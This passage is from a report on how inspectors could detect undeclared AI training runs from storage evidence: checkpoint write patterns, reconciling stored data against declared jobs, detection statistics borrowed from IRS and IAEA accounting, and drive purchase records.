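Researchers have checked a related method against known jobs, though on scientific software. In *Server-side Log Data Analytics for I/O Workload Characterization and Coordination* (2016), Liu combined storage logs and job logs from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to find programs that write heavily so that the scheduler could avoid running them at the same time.

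Liu's program analyzed five months of logs covering 181,969 jobs from 9,998 applications. For each application, it looked for regular bursts of similar size in the storage traffic during its jobs, and it found 95 candidates. Two checks then removed coincidences. The first looked at the storage traffic before and after each job, over a stretch five times as long as the interval between bursts. If the same pattern continued there, the job had probably not caused it. This check left 67 candidates. The second required at least five examples of each application, which left 42.

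Liu got permission to contact the users of 16 of these, and all eight who replied confirmed that their programs wrote heavily. For the largest of the eight, Liu's method estimated bursts of 34 TB every 350 seconds, and the user reported 32.4 TB every 380 seconds. Liu also ran eight artificial programs with known behaviour. The method found the seven that wrote heavily and did not flag the eighth, whose bursts were only 64 GB.

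These errors of 5 and 8 percent are encouraging, because many users share Titan's storage. Large bursts stood out partly because the storage was mostly idle. Ma (2016), in *Mining Supercomputer Jobs' I/O Behavior from System Logs*, reports that individual storage units ran below 1 percent of capacity 88.4 percent of the time.

However, Liu's program used the job log to find where to look in the storage records, and an undeclared run would be missing from the inspector's copy of that log. Liu also had no reliable information on most of the 9,998 applications, so the test gives some idea of false alarms but not of how many heavy writers the program missed.

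### Matching write series to declared jobs

An inspector could do Liu's analysis in the opposite direction, by finding all the regular write series first and then looking for a declared job to explain each one. Every series would have a start and end date, a burst size, an interval, and a set of machines that did the writing. Matching on dates alone would be useless on a busy cluster, since some declared job is almost always running. The size and the machines have to fit as well. Here is an invented example:

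| Series in the storage records | Closest entry in the lab's declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 TB every 30 minutes for 40 days, from 256 machines | Training of a 380-billion-parameter model, same machines and dates | Fits, at 12.1 bytes per parameter |
| 0.76 TB every 10 hours over the same 40 days, from one machine | Evaluation of the same model | Fits, at 2 bytes per parameter |
| 9 TB every night, growing slowly, from four machines | Backup of a customer database | Fits, if the database is that big |
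| 1.4 TB every hour for 12 days, from 64 machines | Answering users' requests | Does not fit |

The last series could consist of full checkpoints of a model with about 100 billion parameters, or of 16-bit weights of a model seven times larger. Answering users' requests doesn't change a model's weights, so it gives the lab no obvious reason to save them every hour. The inspector would ask the lab what wrote the files and ask to see the contents of any that still exist.

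Liu's check on the time before and after a job also helps here. Suppose the lab declares a training job of the right size that ended on March 10, but the bursts continued until March 25. The declared job can't explain the last 15 days, even though it matches the series in every other way.

The lab's declaration has to include the save interval, because the inspector can't work it out from other facts. In the 2026 talk, Lockwood tried to predict the interval from other properties of the jobs, and 63 percent of the variation remained unexplained. The cluster a job ran on accounted for 16 percent, model size for 8 percent and the number of GPUs for 2 percent. Lockwood concluded that users choose the interval more or less arbitrarily. An unusual interval is therefore not a sign of wrongdoing. But if a lab declares an interval of 37 minutes and the records show bursts every 37 minutes, that is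 a much better match than one based on size alone.

To find out which machines wrote the data, an inspector needs more detail than total traffic. According to VAST Data's *Auditing*, the storage system can log the type of each operation, the file path and the requesting machine's network address. VAST Data's *Protocol Auditing Overview* also lists the time and the user's identity. Administrators decide which operations to log, and missing logs cannot be recovered later, so an inspector would need to agree on the settings in advance.

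Some storage systems can tag each write with a job number. VAST Data's *Job-ID Tagging* explains how to do this with Slurm, a common scheduler. Lustre, a file system common on supercomputers, has had a similar feature since 2011. Lustre's *who ate my iops* (2024) describes the default tag, which contains the program's name and the user's number. Tags would make it very quick to match an honest lab's writes to its declared jobs. But the tags come from the compute servers, which the lab usually controls, so a tag that points to a declared job is weaker evidence than a matching size and interval.

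Network records could provide a separate check on which machines were working together. *LLMPrism* (2025) presents a way for cloud providers to recognise training jobs without their customers' help. GPUs in the same job exchange data with each other and not with GPUs in other jobs, so about a minute of network traffic is enough to sort them into groups. If 64 machines formed one such group for 12 days and also wrote 1.4 TB every hour, the two records together would be much stronger evidence of training than either one alone.

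### Innocent look-alikes

Programs other than AI training also write in regular bursts. *Capturing Periodic I/O Using Frequency Techniques* (2023) notes that supercomputer programs often alternate between computing and writing, and that both checkpointing and visualisation make the writing periodic. The storage system receives only a stream of requests, with no marker for where one save ends and the next begins. Investigators have to infer the purpose of the writes from their size, timing and origin, or from the files themselves.

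Database dumps and backups can resemble training checkpoints because both are written at regular intervals. But a nightly dump usually runs at a fixed time, comes from a few database servers, and changes in size with the database. A checkpoint is normally written by many machines at once as many separate files, so counting the files and machines should distinguish the two in most cases.

When a language model answers a question, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. These caches can be large enough to strain storage, according to SNIA's *Discussion and Analysis of the MLPerf Storage Benchmark Suite* (2025). Cache traffic presumably rises and falls with the number of users, and should not produce bursts of identical size at fixed intervals.

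**Scientific simulations** behave most like training runs, because they save checkpoints for the same reason. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) describes a simulation of the universe that ran for 196 hours on 9,000 servers of the Frontier supercomputer. It saved a checkpoint of 150 to 180 TB after each of its 625 steps, or about every 19 minutes on average, and wrote about 100 petabytes in total. The servers wrote each checkpoint to their own drives first and then copied it to shared storage, while other processes deleted the old ones. Someone using VAST's method, at 14 bytes per parameter, would mistake this for the training of a model with 11 to 13 trillion parameters.

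The timing of the saves would distinguish the simulation from a training run. Its early steps took only a few minutes of computing, so later steps must have taken well over the average of 19 minutes. In a training run, the time per step stays about the same unless someone changes the settings. The simulation's checkpoints also varied in size by up to a fifth, whereas a model's full checkpoints barely vary. A simulation with steady step times and constant output would be harder to distinguish by its traffic. The inspector would then need to open a file, because particle positions look nothing like weight matrices and their optimizer averages.

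**Evaluation copies.** Labs convert some checkpoints to weights-only files to test the model during training. If they do this at regular intervals, an analyst who assumes 14 bytes per parameter could mistake the copies for checkpoints of a second, smaller model. But each copy follows a save of the declared run and is about a sixth the size of that save. The copying program also has to read the full checkpoint first, unless it runs on the training servers and still has the weights in memory.

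**Restarts.** After a crash, the same run may resume with a different save interval or on different machines, so its saves can look like a new series. Restarts usually leave a trace in the read records. Lockwood aligned the records of 733 restarts and found one burst of reading at the start, followed by regular writes and no regular reading. A new run may also begin with a burst of reading as it loads its training data, but the file path in an audit log can show whether the machines were reading an old checkpoint. The absence of such reads is only weak evidence against a restart, since a restarted run can sometimes use the copies on its servers' own drives.

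Reads of old checkpoints could also expose a misleading declaration. Scher and Thiergart warn that a data center operator could register one large training run as several smaller jobs. If the checkpoints go through shared storage, each job after the first would begin by reading the previous job's last checkpoint, and all the jobs would write checkpoints of the same size.

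## How would an inspector reconcile stored data with declared jobs?

An inspector can compare the total amount of stored data with the amount the declared jobs would account for. This is ordinary bookkeeping and, unlike a search for regular bursts of writes, it doesn't depend on when the data was written. Most of the difficulty is in establishing how much data the lab held at the start of the period and forecasting how much innocent data it should hold.

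### The ledger

Over any period, the contents of a storage system obey one equation:

opening stock + data written − data deleted = closing stock

The left side can come from storage telemetry and the right side from a scan of the disks, so the equation tests the telemetry. If the two sides differ by more than small items such as files awaiting deletion, the log is incomplete. Finding an undeclared run takes a further subtraction:

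unexplained bytes = closing stock − data that the declared jobs and other known uses should have left

In an invented example, a lab stores 40 petabytes, and the ledger covers six months. During that time the lab secretly trained a model the size of the large K2-Horizon model and kept its 90 milestones as full checkpoints, which take up an estimated 410 TB.

| | All data (TB) | Model files only (TB) |
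|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 37,000 | 3,300 |
| Written | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Deleted | 22,000 | 13,300 |
| Closing stock | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Predicted from declared jobs and known uses | 39,590 | 3,590 |
| Unexplained | 410 | 410 |

The forecast in this table is exactly right, so the remainder equals the hidden run. In practice the remainder would also include the forecast's errors, which could be much larger than 410 TB. An inspector should also question a negative remainder. If the disks hold much less data than the declared jobs should have left, the lab may have overstated those jobs to hide an undeclared one.

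The ledger should count each file once, at its own size, so that every line uses the same unit. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the storage behind the training runs of ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok. Its file system keeps three copies of each file by default, so 410 TB of checkpoints occupy 1.23 petabytes of disk. Before a very large job starts, ByteDance also makes up to 128 temporary copies of the files that thousands of GPUs will read at once. An inspector who measured occupied disk space would therefore record growth on a day when nobody created any new data.

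### The opening balance

If a hidden run finished before the first count, its checkpoints are part of the opening stock and will never show up as growth. The inspector therefore needs an explanation of the opening stock, at least folder by folder, before relying on later changes.

Errors in the opening figure also carry over into the result. Suppose the inspector overlooks a retired file system with 500 TB on it, and the lab later copies the contents to its main storage. The ledger then contains 500 TB of new data that no declared job explains, although the lab did nothing wrong. If the opening figure is instead 500 TB too high, the error masks the 410 TB from the hidden run.

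American tax investigators have the same problem. The IRS's *Methods of Proof* (2024), a chapter of the agency's manual for criminal investigators, explains the net worth method, which they use mostly when a suspect has no adequate books. The investigator starts with the year's growth in the person's net worth (assets minus debts), adds living expenses, and subtracts gifts, inheritances and other untaxed money. After the usual deductions, the investigator treats any excess over the income on the tax return as unreported income. If the opening net worth is understated, the year's gain looks too large, and vice versa.

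The leading case on the net worth method is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holland v. United States* (1954). The government calculated that a married couple's net worth had grown by $32,000 in 1948, a year for which they reported $10,211 of taxable income. The Hollands replied that the opening figure left out $104,000 in cash they had saved before 1933. The government had no direct evidence against this, but it argued that people with so much cash would not have put up with the couple's hardships between 1926 and 1940, and that their tax returns back to 1913 showed too little income for such savings. The Court upheld the conviction, but held that the method can be used only if the opening net worth is established with "reasonable certainty."

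Meeting that standard can take a lot of work. In one case the IRS manual recommends as an example, the agent checked with 47 banks, 71 brokerage firms and 13 lenders. In *C. A. Dupree v. United States*, an appeals court applying the *Holland* standard found the proof of the taxpayer's starting funds inadequate.

Unexplained growth in a lab's stored data could come from old data copied from equipment that nobody counted, such as a decommissioned cluster or a research group's private archive. To rule this out, the inspector needs a list of every storage system the lab owns or rents, and some way to check that the list is complete.

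The manual also has a method for cases where nobody can establish the opening balance directly. The investigator starts from an earlier date when the balance was certain, for example just after a bankruptcy that left the person with nothing. Adding all income since then and subtracting all known spending gives the most cash the person could have had. For a storage system, the starting date can be its installation, when it was empty. If the telemetry goes back that far, the inspector can add up all writes since then, subtract all deletions, and compare the result with the amount of data on the disks.

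Later counts are easier than the first. The IAEA, which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, uses the closing inventory of one period as the opening inventory of the next. It also seals material it has measured, which reduces the need to measure it again. For files, an inspector could use hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file that change if the file changes. Hashing 40 petabytes means reading all of it once, which would take about four and a half days at 100 GB per second. On the next visit, the inspector would need explanations only for files that are new or whose hashes have changed.

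### What else is on the disks

To forecast the legitimate data, the inspector needs to know what a training operation normally stores. Chen and colleagues collected records of 30,000 training jobs at ByteDance over 90 days. They examined five large jobs in detail, which ran on clusters of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs and accounted for 70 percent of the GPU hours. An inspector could predict the storage of such large jobs individually, but would probably have to estimate the thousands of small ones as a group.

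| Type of data | Size at ByteDance | What the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text dataset | about 20 TB in 20,000 files | list of datasets and versions |
| Multimodal dataset (text, images, audio, video) | about 6 PB in over 3 million files | list of datasets and versions |
| Checkpoint | 1 to 10 TB each | parameter count, rotation settings |
| Logits, if the job saves them | 0.18 to 1.99 GB per server per step | logging settings |
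| Evaluation copies | 3.2 TB per evaluation of one large model | evaluation schedule |

The multimodal dataset is 300 times the size of the text dataset and about fifteen times the 410 TB that the hidden run kept. If the lab made a cleaned-up second version and forgot to list it, the forecast would be wrong by 6 PB.

Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into predictions. Developers save them to diagnose problems, usually early in a run or after changing settings, and often stop once the run is stable. In the large text job that Chen and colleagues traced, each server saved 1.99 GB of logits at every step and 7.03 GB of checkpoint data every 200 steps. Over 200 steps, each server therefore saved 398 GB of logits, 57 times as much as its checkpoint data.

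The servers' shares add up to a checkpoint of 5 to 10 TB, which implies 700 to 1,400 servers. At 8.27 seconds per step, they would write 410 TB of logits in 20 to 40 minutes. The forecast for this job therefore depends heavily on whether the developers logged the logits and how long they kept them, neither of which would appear in an ordinary job list.

Evaluation leaves more copies of a model's weights. For one multimodal model, each evaluation wrote 1.74 TB of merged weights, then 1.44 TB of the same weights rearranged for the machines that run the tests. ByteDance ran 3,589 evaluations in 30 days, which would have written about 11 petabytes if each had been this large. The evaluation clusters are often in a different data center from the training cluster, so a site may hold model files even if no declared job trained a model there. Each site's ledger would need a line for data copied in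 from elsewhere, and the inspector would have to check that line against the other site's records.

Labs also make different choices about how to store the same data. ByteDance stores its videos compressed and decodes them during training. Decoding them in advance would make them more than 40 times larger, and Chen and colleagues rejected it partly because a dataset measured in petabytes would take up exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). A lab that decoded even part of its video in advance would hold far more data than an inspector would forecast from ByteDance's practice.

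All this is only the data for training. ByteDance's file system holds exabytes from many parts of the business. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe a system of the same general kind, a data platform with more than 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets and over 3,500 employees using it. Staff use the platform for analysis, such as looking up user numbers, and the paper does not mention checkpoints, but the platform's size still gives an idea of how much other data surrounds a lab's model files. The 410 TB from the hidden run would be about 0.07 percent of it. A single folder would not stand out by size either, since the average dataset on the platform is about 8.6 TB, comparable to a full checkpoint of a model with 700 billion parameters.

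### How large must an excess be?

Every forecast has errors, so the inspector needs a threshold above which to question the remainder. A low threshold causes many false alarms, and a high one misses hidden runs. The usual procedure is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the threshold accordingly.

Suppose the forecast errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation σ, meaning that about two thirds of the errors are smaller than σ. If the inspector accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of checks on honest labs, the threshold is 1.645σ. A hidden run that left H terabytes then raises an alarm with probability

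Φ(H/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

In the invented example, let the forecast be off by 1 percent of the closing stock. That gives a σ of 400 TB for all data and 40 TB for model files. Both values are assumptions, since nobody has published such errors for an AI lab, and 1 percent is probably optimistic for all data. The resulting chances of an alarm are:

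| Left by the hidden run | All data, σ = 400 TB | Model files only, σ = 40 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 410 TB (milestones as full checkpoints) | 27% | almost 100% |
| 68 TB (milestones as weights only) | 7% | 52% |
| 4 TB (less than one full checkpoint) | 5% | 6% |

If the inspector counts all data, the threshold is 658 TB, which is more than the 410 TB the hidden run left. The run then raises an alarm only if the forecast is at least 248 TB too low, which happens 27 percent of the time. If the inspector counts only model files, the threshold falls to 66 TB. The 410 TB are then certain to raise an alarm, and the 68 TB have about an even chance of doing so. With either threshold, a lab that kept only its most recent checkpoint (the last row) is hardly more likely to raise an alarm than a lab that hid nothing.

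Counting only model files works better because it excludes logits, videos and customer records, which are hard to predict. But the inspector then needs enough access to identify the model files. An unrecognised checkpoint would be grouped with the other data, where 410 TB is hard to notice.

Lowering the false alarm rate also lowers the chance of detection. The IAEA generally sets a low false alarm rate for its own tests, for example 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of detecting the 410 TB among all data falls from 27 to 10 percent, and the chance of detecting the 68 TB among model files falls from 52 to 27 percent. But the lower rate clearly helps if checks are frequent. An honest lab tested every month would have an 11 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year at a 1 percent rate, compared with 46 percent at a 5 percent rate.

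The bell curve is a simplification, because single large mistakes, such as forgetting to list a 6-petabyte dataset, are likely to be more common than it predicts. They would cause extra false alarms, though the lab could usually clear these up quickly by pointing to the unlisted data.

### Errors that grow with the site

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar calculation for decades. They start with the opening inventory, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what the operator finds at the closing count. The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for", and a positive figure means that material is missing. A storage inspector is looking for unexplained extra data rather than missing material, but the statistics are the same.

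The material accounts of plants that process plutonium as a liquid or powder never balance exactly, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects the error in the balance to have a standard deviation of 0.2 percent at uranium enrichment plants and 1 percent at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. The error grows with the amount of material, but the amount of plutonium that inspectors worry about stays at 8 kilograms, roughly what a state might need for a bomb.

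Two Japanese plants show the effect. The Tokai plant separated 259 kilograms of plutonium in 2004, and operators planned to separate about 3.5 tonnes in tests at the new Rokkasho plant, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's page *Data*. An error of 1 percent is 2.6 kilograms at Tokai and 35 kilograms at Rokkasho. With the 5 percent threshold used above, a loss of 8 kilograms would raise an alarm 93 percent of the time at Tokai and 8 percent of the time at Rokkasho. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that the agency could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*.

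The same problem arises as storage grows. If the lab's data grows from 40 to 600 petabytes and the forecast of the total stays accurate to within 1 percent, σ rises from 400 TB to 6 petabytes, and the chance of detecting the 410 TB falls to 6 percent. A 90 percent chance of detection would require a σ of about 140 TB, or 0.02 percent of 600 petabytes. Probably no one could forecast a technology company's data that accurately.

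More frequent counts would help only if the inspector also kept a running total. Spread evenly over six months, the 410 TB would be a little over 2 TB a day, too little for a daily check to detect. CNIC makes the same point about plutonium, where yearly discrepancies of less than 8 kilograms could add up to more than that over several years. The IAEA therefore also tracks the cumulative figure. Random errors partly cancel out in a running total, but a systematic error, such as a wrong assumption about how fast users' data grows, builds up just as data from a hidden training run would.

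The agency also warns about unverified entries. Operators can write off material as waste, and a state could use unverified write-offs to bring the discrepancy to any value it likes. In the storage ledger, deletions are the main entry to verify, because a balanced ledger proves very little if the figure for deleted data comes only from the lab.

### Counting folders instead of bytes

Stored files are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that an inspector can list. For countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies, unlike powders and liquids, the IAEA expects a discrepancy of zero. Any other result indicates a problem that needs investigating, such as an accounting mistake. If the inspector has a list of all model files and the declaration lists the checkpoints that each job kept, the inspector can compare the two without a forecast. The 4 TB checkpoint that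 was invisible in the totals would then appear on one list but not the other.

Comparing the names, sizes and dates of all the folders is quick work for a computer. Opening them to check that the contents match the labels is slower, and there a sample may be enough. The IAEA uses this formula for the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The number of items an inspector has to check depends on the total number of items, how many of them are false, and the acceptable chance of missing every false one. Suppose a lab's 4 petabytes of model files consist of 1,000 checkpoint folders, and 90 of them hold milestone checkpoints from a hidden run, labeled as belonging to a declared job. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 90, the inspector has to open about 26 folders chosen at random. If only one folder is false, the inspector has to open 900.

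The formula assumes that an inspector who opens a false folder will recognise it. That is easy if the model in the folder differs in size from the declared one. If both models have the same layout, the inspector has to compare the weights themselves.

### Data written but not kept

The hidden run in the example wrote about 8,200 TB but kept only 410 TB, because rotation deleted the rest. The run therefore leaves a much larger trace in the "written" line for model files than in the closing stock. That line totals 14,000 TB, and the declared jobs account for 5,800 TB of it. Even if the forecast for those jobs had a standard deviation of 10 percent, or 580 TB, the excess would be about 14 times the standard deviation.

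When a tax suspect spends everything they earn, their net worth does not grow, so the IRS compares the year's spending with reported income. It calls this the expenditures method and recommends presenting it with the net worth calculation, because both need the same investigative work. A storage inspector could likewise check both the data stored at the end of a period and the total written during it against the declared jobs.

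Comparing writes requires telemetry for the whole period, which the lab usually controls, while anyone with access to the disks can measure the data left at the end. Neither calculation includes saves that stayed on the GPU servers' own drives. Comparing writes also works much better for model files than for all data, since a few days of saving logits can add more to the total than months of checkpoints.

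### Innocent explanations

The inspector has to ask the lab about any stored data that the declared jobs don't explain, and the tax cases offer the most developed rules for what should happen next. In *Holland*, the Supreme Court called the net worth method "so fraught with danger for the innocent" that courts must examine its use closely. According to the IRS manual, the decision requires the government to disprove reasonable explanations consistent with innocence and to establish that the growth in net worth came from taxable income.

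The manual tells agents to pursue any lead that would clear the suspect if true. If the government doesn't investigate such a lead, the trial judge may treat the suspect's account as true and keep the case from the jury. But agents don't have to pursue leads that nobody could reasonably verify. The Hollands lost partly because the events they relied on were too far in the past and the government's other evidence about their finances was convincing.

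An inspection agency could adopt the same rule, so that a checkable explanation counts as true until the inspector has checked it. Many of the likely explanations for unexplained data are easy to test:

- If the lab says that a folder is an open model it downloaded, the file's hash should match the published one.
- A duplicate should have the same hashes as files that the inspector has already counted.
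- Data restored from an old archive should still exist in the archive, or at least appear in the archive's records.
- Logits should come from a declared job whose settings show that logging was on.

An inspector would also need to link the storage growth to training, just as the government must link growth in wealth to taxable income. In *Holland*, the government had independent evidence of a likely source of the money. In *United States v. Massei* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such evidence isn't essential if the government rules out every untaxed source. An inspector could similarly look for a likely source of the unexplained data, such as heavy GPU use that the declared jobs do not account for on the same dates, or try to rule out every innocent source. The second approach is realistic for a few thousand checkpoint folders but not for a company's whole data store.

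Neither route establishes intent. The Court held in *Holland* that proving willfulness requires independent evidence beyond the understated income itself. A run may be missing from the declared job records because someone concealed it, or because the script that exports the scheduler's log skipped a cluster.

The net worth method also assumes that an innocent party can explain a discrepancy, which may not be true of AI labs. Alexi's *The limitations of the net worth method in income tax lawsuits* quotes a passage of the *Holland* opinion that makes this assumption about taxpayers. A person can usually remember an inheritance, but an honest company with 70,000 datasets may not know what some of them are. Xu and colleagues quote an OpenAI employee who complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ and which to use.

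An inspector who treated every unexplained file as suspicious would mostly catch labs with poor records. As a precaution, the inspector could ask the lab, before the opening count, for an inventory that lists each dataset's owner and the reason for keeping it. The lab would then have time to investigate files it couldn't explain before the inspector asked about them.

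## What do storage purchases and capacity growth show?

An inspector who distrusts a lab's storage records can check its purchases instead, because the seller also keeps a record of each order. Purchases are a poor guide to a single training run, which needs very few drives, but they are more useful for finding a whole storage system that the lab did not declare.

### Bought, installed, filled and written

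"Storage" can mean four quantities. Capacity bought is what the lab has ordered, and capacity installed is what runs in its machines. Space filled is the amount of data on the drives today. Data written is the total amount the lab saved over a period, including files it has since deleted.

| Quantity | Where the record is | When it changes relative to a run |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity bought | Orders, contracts and invoices, at the lab and the seller | Months or years before |
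| Capacity installed | The lab's equipment list, with each drive's serial number | Usually weeks or months before |
| Space filled | File-system totals | Rises during the run, falls when the lab deletes files |
| Data written | Storage telemetry | Rises with every save and never falls |

Every drive has a serial number that its server can read electronically, so an inspector can compare the equipment list with the racks, and both with the maker's shipping list. Shipped drives missing from the racks may be spares, broken units, or part of a system at another site. The equipment list also needs each drive's capacity, because a lab can add storage without adding drives. For example, replacing 1,000 worn-out 28 TB drives with 44 TB ones adds 16 petabytes.

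The Solar Open run shows how little the first two quantities can reveal. At the end of the monitored period, the cluster's storage system still had 1,289 TB free, enough for two more runs that each left as much data behind, so a second, undeclared run would not have required new drives.

A training run can write far more data than it keeps. Haratsch (2026), an engineer at the chip company Marvell, estimates in the talk *Data Storage Innovations for Scalable AI Infrastructure* that a 30-day run of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, saving every half hour, writes more than 50 petabytes and keeps about 200 TB. The first number is higher than the talk's other figures imply, since 1,440 saves at 6 to 8 bytes per parameter come to between 14 and 18 petabytes. The estimate probably counts each checkpoint three times, as it moves from the servers' own drives to a shared file system and then to object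 storage, which would give 41 to 55 petabytes. If so, an inspector with telemetry from only one of the three would see about a third of the total.

### How many drives does one run need?

In the previous section's example, the hidden run kept 410 TB of milestone checkpoints, which needs fifteen 28 TB hard drives. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of such a drive at around 500 euros in early 2026, or about 7,500 euros for fifteen. By the end of July, the price tracker *18TB Lowest Index Median, 28TB Best Listing* (2026) listed a new 28 TB external drive at $849.99, so fifteen would have cost about $12,750.

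| What the lab keeps | Terabytes | 28 TB drives | At 500 euros each | At $850 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones as 16-bit weights | 68 | 3 | €1,500 | $2,550 |
| Milestones as full checkpoints | 410 | 15 | €7,500 | $12,750 |
| The same, in three copies | 1,230 | 44 | €22,000 | $37,400 |
| Every checkpoint the run saved | 8,200 | 293 | €146,500 | $249,050 |

Drives are only part of the cost of a storage system, which also needs servers, memory and network equipment. Cernuda, Byna and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Future Direction of the Data Storage Research Community*, priced a complete 54-petabyte research system, including 32 AI chips, at $9.6 million in mid-2026. At that rate, 410 TB would cost about $73,000, still a trivial amount for a company that can afford to train a model of this size.

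Purchasing records can't reveal a single hidden run anyway, because routine drive replacements would hide the purchase. If the lab in the example keeps three copies of its 40 petabytes, as ByteDance does by default, it needs about 4,300 drives of this size. If 1.5 percent of them fail each year, a reasonable assumption for data centers, the lab buys about 64 replacements a year, more than the 44 drives that the hidden run would fill.

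### What purchases could reveal

A whole undeclared storage system would be harder to hide. A system with 40 petabytes of usable space needs at least 1,400 of these drives, even with no spare copies, and would cost around $7 million at the price per petabyte above. Several people handle an order of that size, and the equipment arrives on trucks. If the lab's equipment list includes no such system, the inspector can ask where the equipment went.

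Electricity use would be less help in finding storage. Lockwood compares two 40.1-petabyte systems. One draws 26.4 kW, and the other, which is about ten times faster, draws 217 kW. The 191 kW difference is about what 100 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs use. In a data center with tens of thousands of GPUs, a power meter for the whole site would hardly register either system.

An archive that is too big for the declared work also needs explaining. Suppose a lab declares only text models and orders 20 petabytes of hard drives for long-term storage. Lockwood estimates that text takes up a few terabytes per trillion tokens, or dozens of terabytes for a leading model. Haratsch's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model trained on 33 trillion tokens, is 66 terabytes. Adding a hundred full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model brings the total to 1.2 to 1.7 petabytes, so more than 18 petabytes would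 have no declared purpose. The lab may have a good reason, such as a video dataset for a future project, but it should be able to name the project and show some of the data.

This check works best if the lab declares the purpose of large orders in advance. The inspector can then return a year later to see whether the archive holds the kind of data the lab described. Without a declared purpose, the inspector has to judge the order against some idea of how much storage is normal.

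### How much storage is normal?

Chip accounting gives the inspector a count of GPUs, so a standard ratio of storage to GPUs would be useful, but the published figures vary too widely to provide one. VAST Data's 2024 slide deck, *Experiences Building AI Data Infrastructure at Exascale*, reports 0.3 TB per GPU for a text chatbot in 2022 and 15 TB for a model that also handles images and video in 2024, and projects 40 TB for 2025. VAST sells storage, so it had a reason to expect growth. Haratsch lists typical capacities for each level of a large data center, which can be divided by the number of GPUs at that level.

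| Source of the figure | Terabytes per GPU |
|---|---|
| VAST Data, text model, 2022 | 0.3 |
| Solar Open cluster, text model | 4.5 |
| VAST Data, images and video, 2024 | 15 |
| VAST Data, images and video, 2025 (projected) | 40 |
| Haratsch, drives inside the GPU servers | 7.5 |
| Haratsch, flash storage shared by 576 GPUs | 17 to 69 |
| Haratsch, storage for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs | about 10 |
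| Haratsch, archive for a site with 100,000 GPUs | about 10 |

Haratsch's four levels are separate equipment, so a site with all four would have about 45 to 97 TB of storage per GPU. For 100,000 GPUs that is 4.5 to 9.7 exabytes, and the hidden run's 410 TB would be less than 0.01% of it. When Upstage trained Solar Open, also a text model, it had fifteen times VAST's text figure of 0.3 TB per GPU, and more than half of that storage was empty. An inspector who treated VAST's figure as normal for text would have found Upstage's storage suspicious.

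Video is one reason for the spread, as ByteDance's 6-petabyte multimodal dataset illustrates. Another is the KV cache needed to answer users. Haratsch estimates that a million-token conversation with DeepSeek V4 Pro can produce about 350 GB of cache, so around 1,200 of them would take up as much space as the hidden run's milestones. NVIDIA (2026) announced a storage platform for this kind of data in January. The bank Citi estimates, according to Wccftech, that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems could need 16 TB of flash per GPU to store it. If NVIDIA shipped 100,000 racks in 2027, they would need 115 exabytes at that rate, or 9.3 percent of global demand for flash.

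Haratsch and Seagate, one of the largest hard-drive makers, both expect inference, the use of finished models, to become the main long-term driver of storage demand. According to *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Seagate's October 2026 call with investors, chief executive Dave Mosley expects billions of AI agents within ten years, which will keep generating data that companies will want to retain and reuse. Seagate has a financial interest in that forecast, but a lab whose storage doubles in a year can now plausibly attribute the growth to its users, whether or not it has trained anything new.

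The type of storage can help test that explanation. In Haratsch's scheme, active caches sit on flash, close to the GPUs, while hard drives and tape hold training data and generated datasets for the long term. If a lab says it ordered a large number of archive drives for its cache, the inspector should ask why it didn't buy flash. Logs of user conversations are a more plausible explanation, since a company may well keep those for years.

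### Shortages and stockpiling

The link between buying and using storage has weakened since 2025, because buyers now order years ahead. In October 2025, Seagate said in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that its production of nearline drives, the high-capacity hard drives made for data centers, was largely committed through 2026. The head of its rival Western Digital, quoted in heise's *WD and Seagate confirm*, reported firm orders for 2026 from the company's seven largest customers and an agreement with one of them through 2028. By October 2026, according to 鲍, Seagate had allocated most of its nearline supply into 2028 and some of it to 2030.

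Delivery times have grown as well. NewMaxx (2025), in *HDD delivery delays extend to 2 years*, relays a report by the trade paper DigiTimes that some buyers faced waits of more than two years. This is second-hand, but it fits the drive makers' own accounts. A lab that waits two years for its drives has to order them before it knows which models it will train, so an inspector can infer almost nothing about the date of a run from the date of an order.

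Storage prices have also risen. TechRadar (2026) notes that Seagate's 28 TB external drive cost $390 in January 2025, and that the price tracker listed the same model at $849.99 eighteen months later. Shanklin's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (2026) reports that hard drives and flash drives had both doubled in price. Larger buyers paid more too. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that contract prices for hard drives rose for five quarters in a row, as makers served data centers first. Cernuda and colleagues found that enterprise flash had roughly tripled in price.

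Buyers who expect higher prices and long waits have good reason to order more storage than they need. Honest labs will therefore own drives that no declared project uses, so unused capacity is weak evidence of undeclared training. A lab with a stockpile can also store the output of an undeclared run without buying more drives.

Higher prices could also encourage labs to delete more. Keeping every checkpoint from the hidden run would cost about $250,000 in drives at the July 2026 price, compared with roughly 147,000 euros at the start of the year. Neither sum matters much to a large lab, but a storage team with a fixed budget and a two-year wait for new drives will probably delete files sooner, leaving fewer old ones for the inspector to find.

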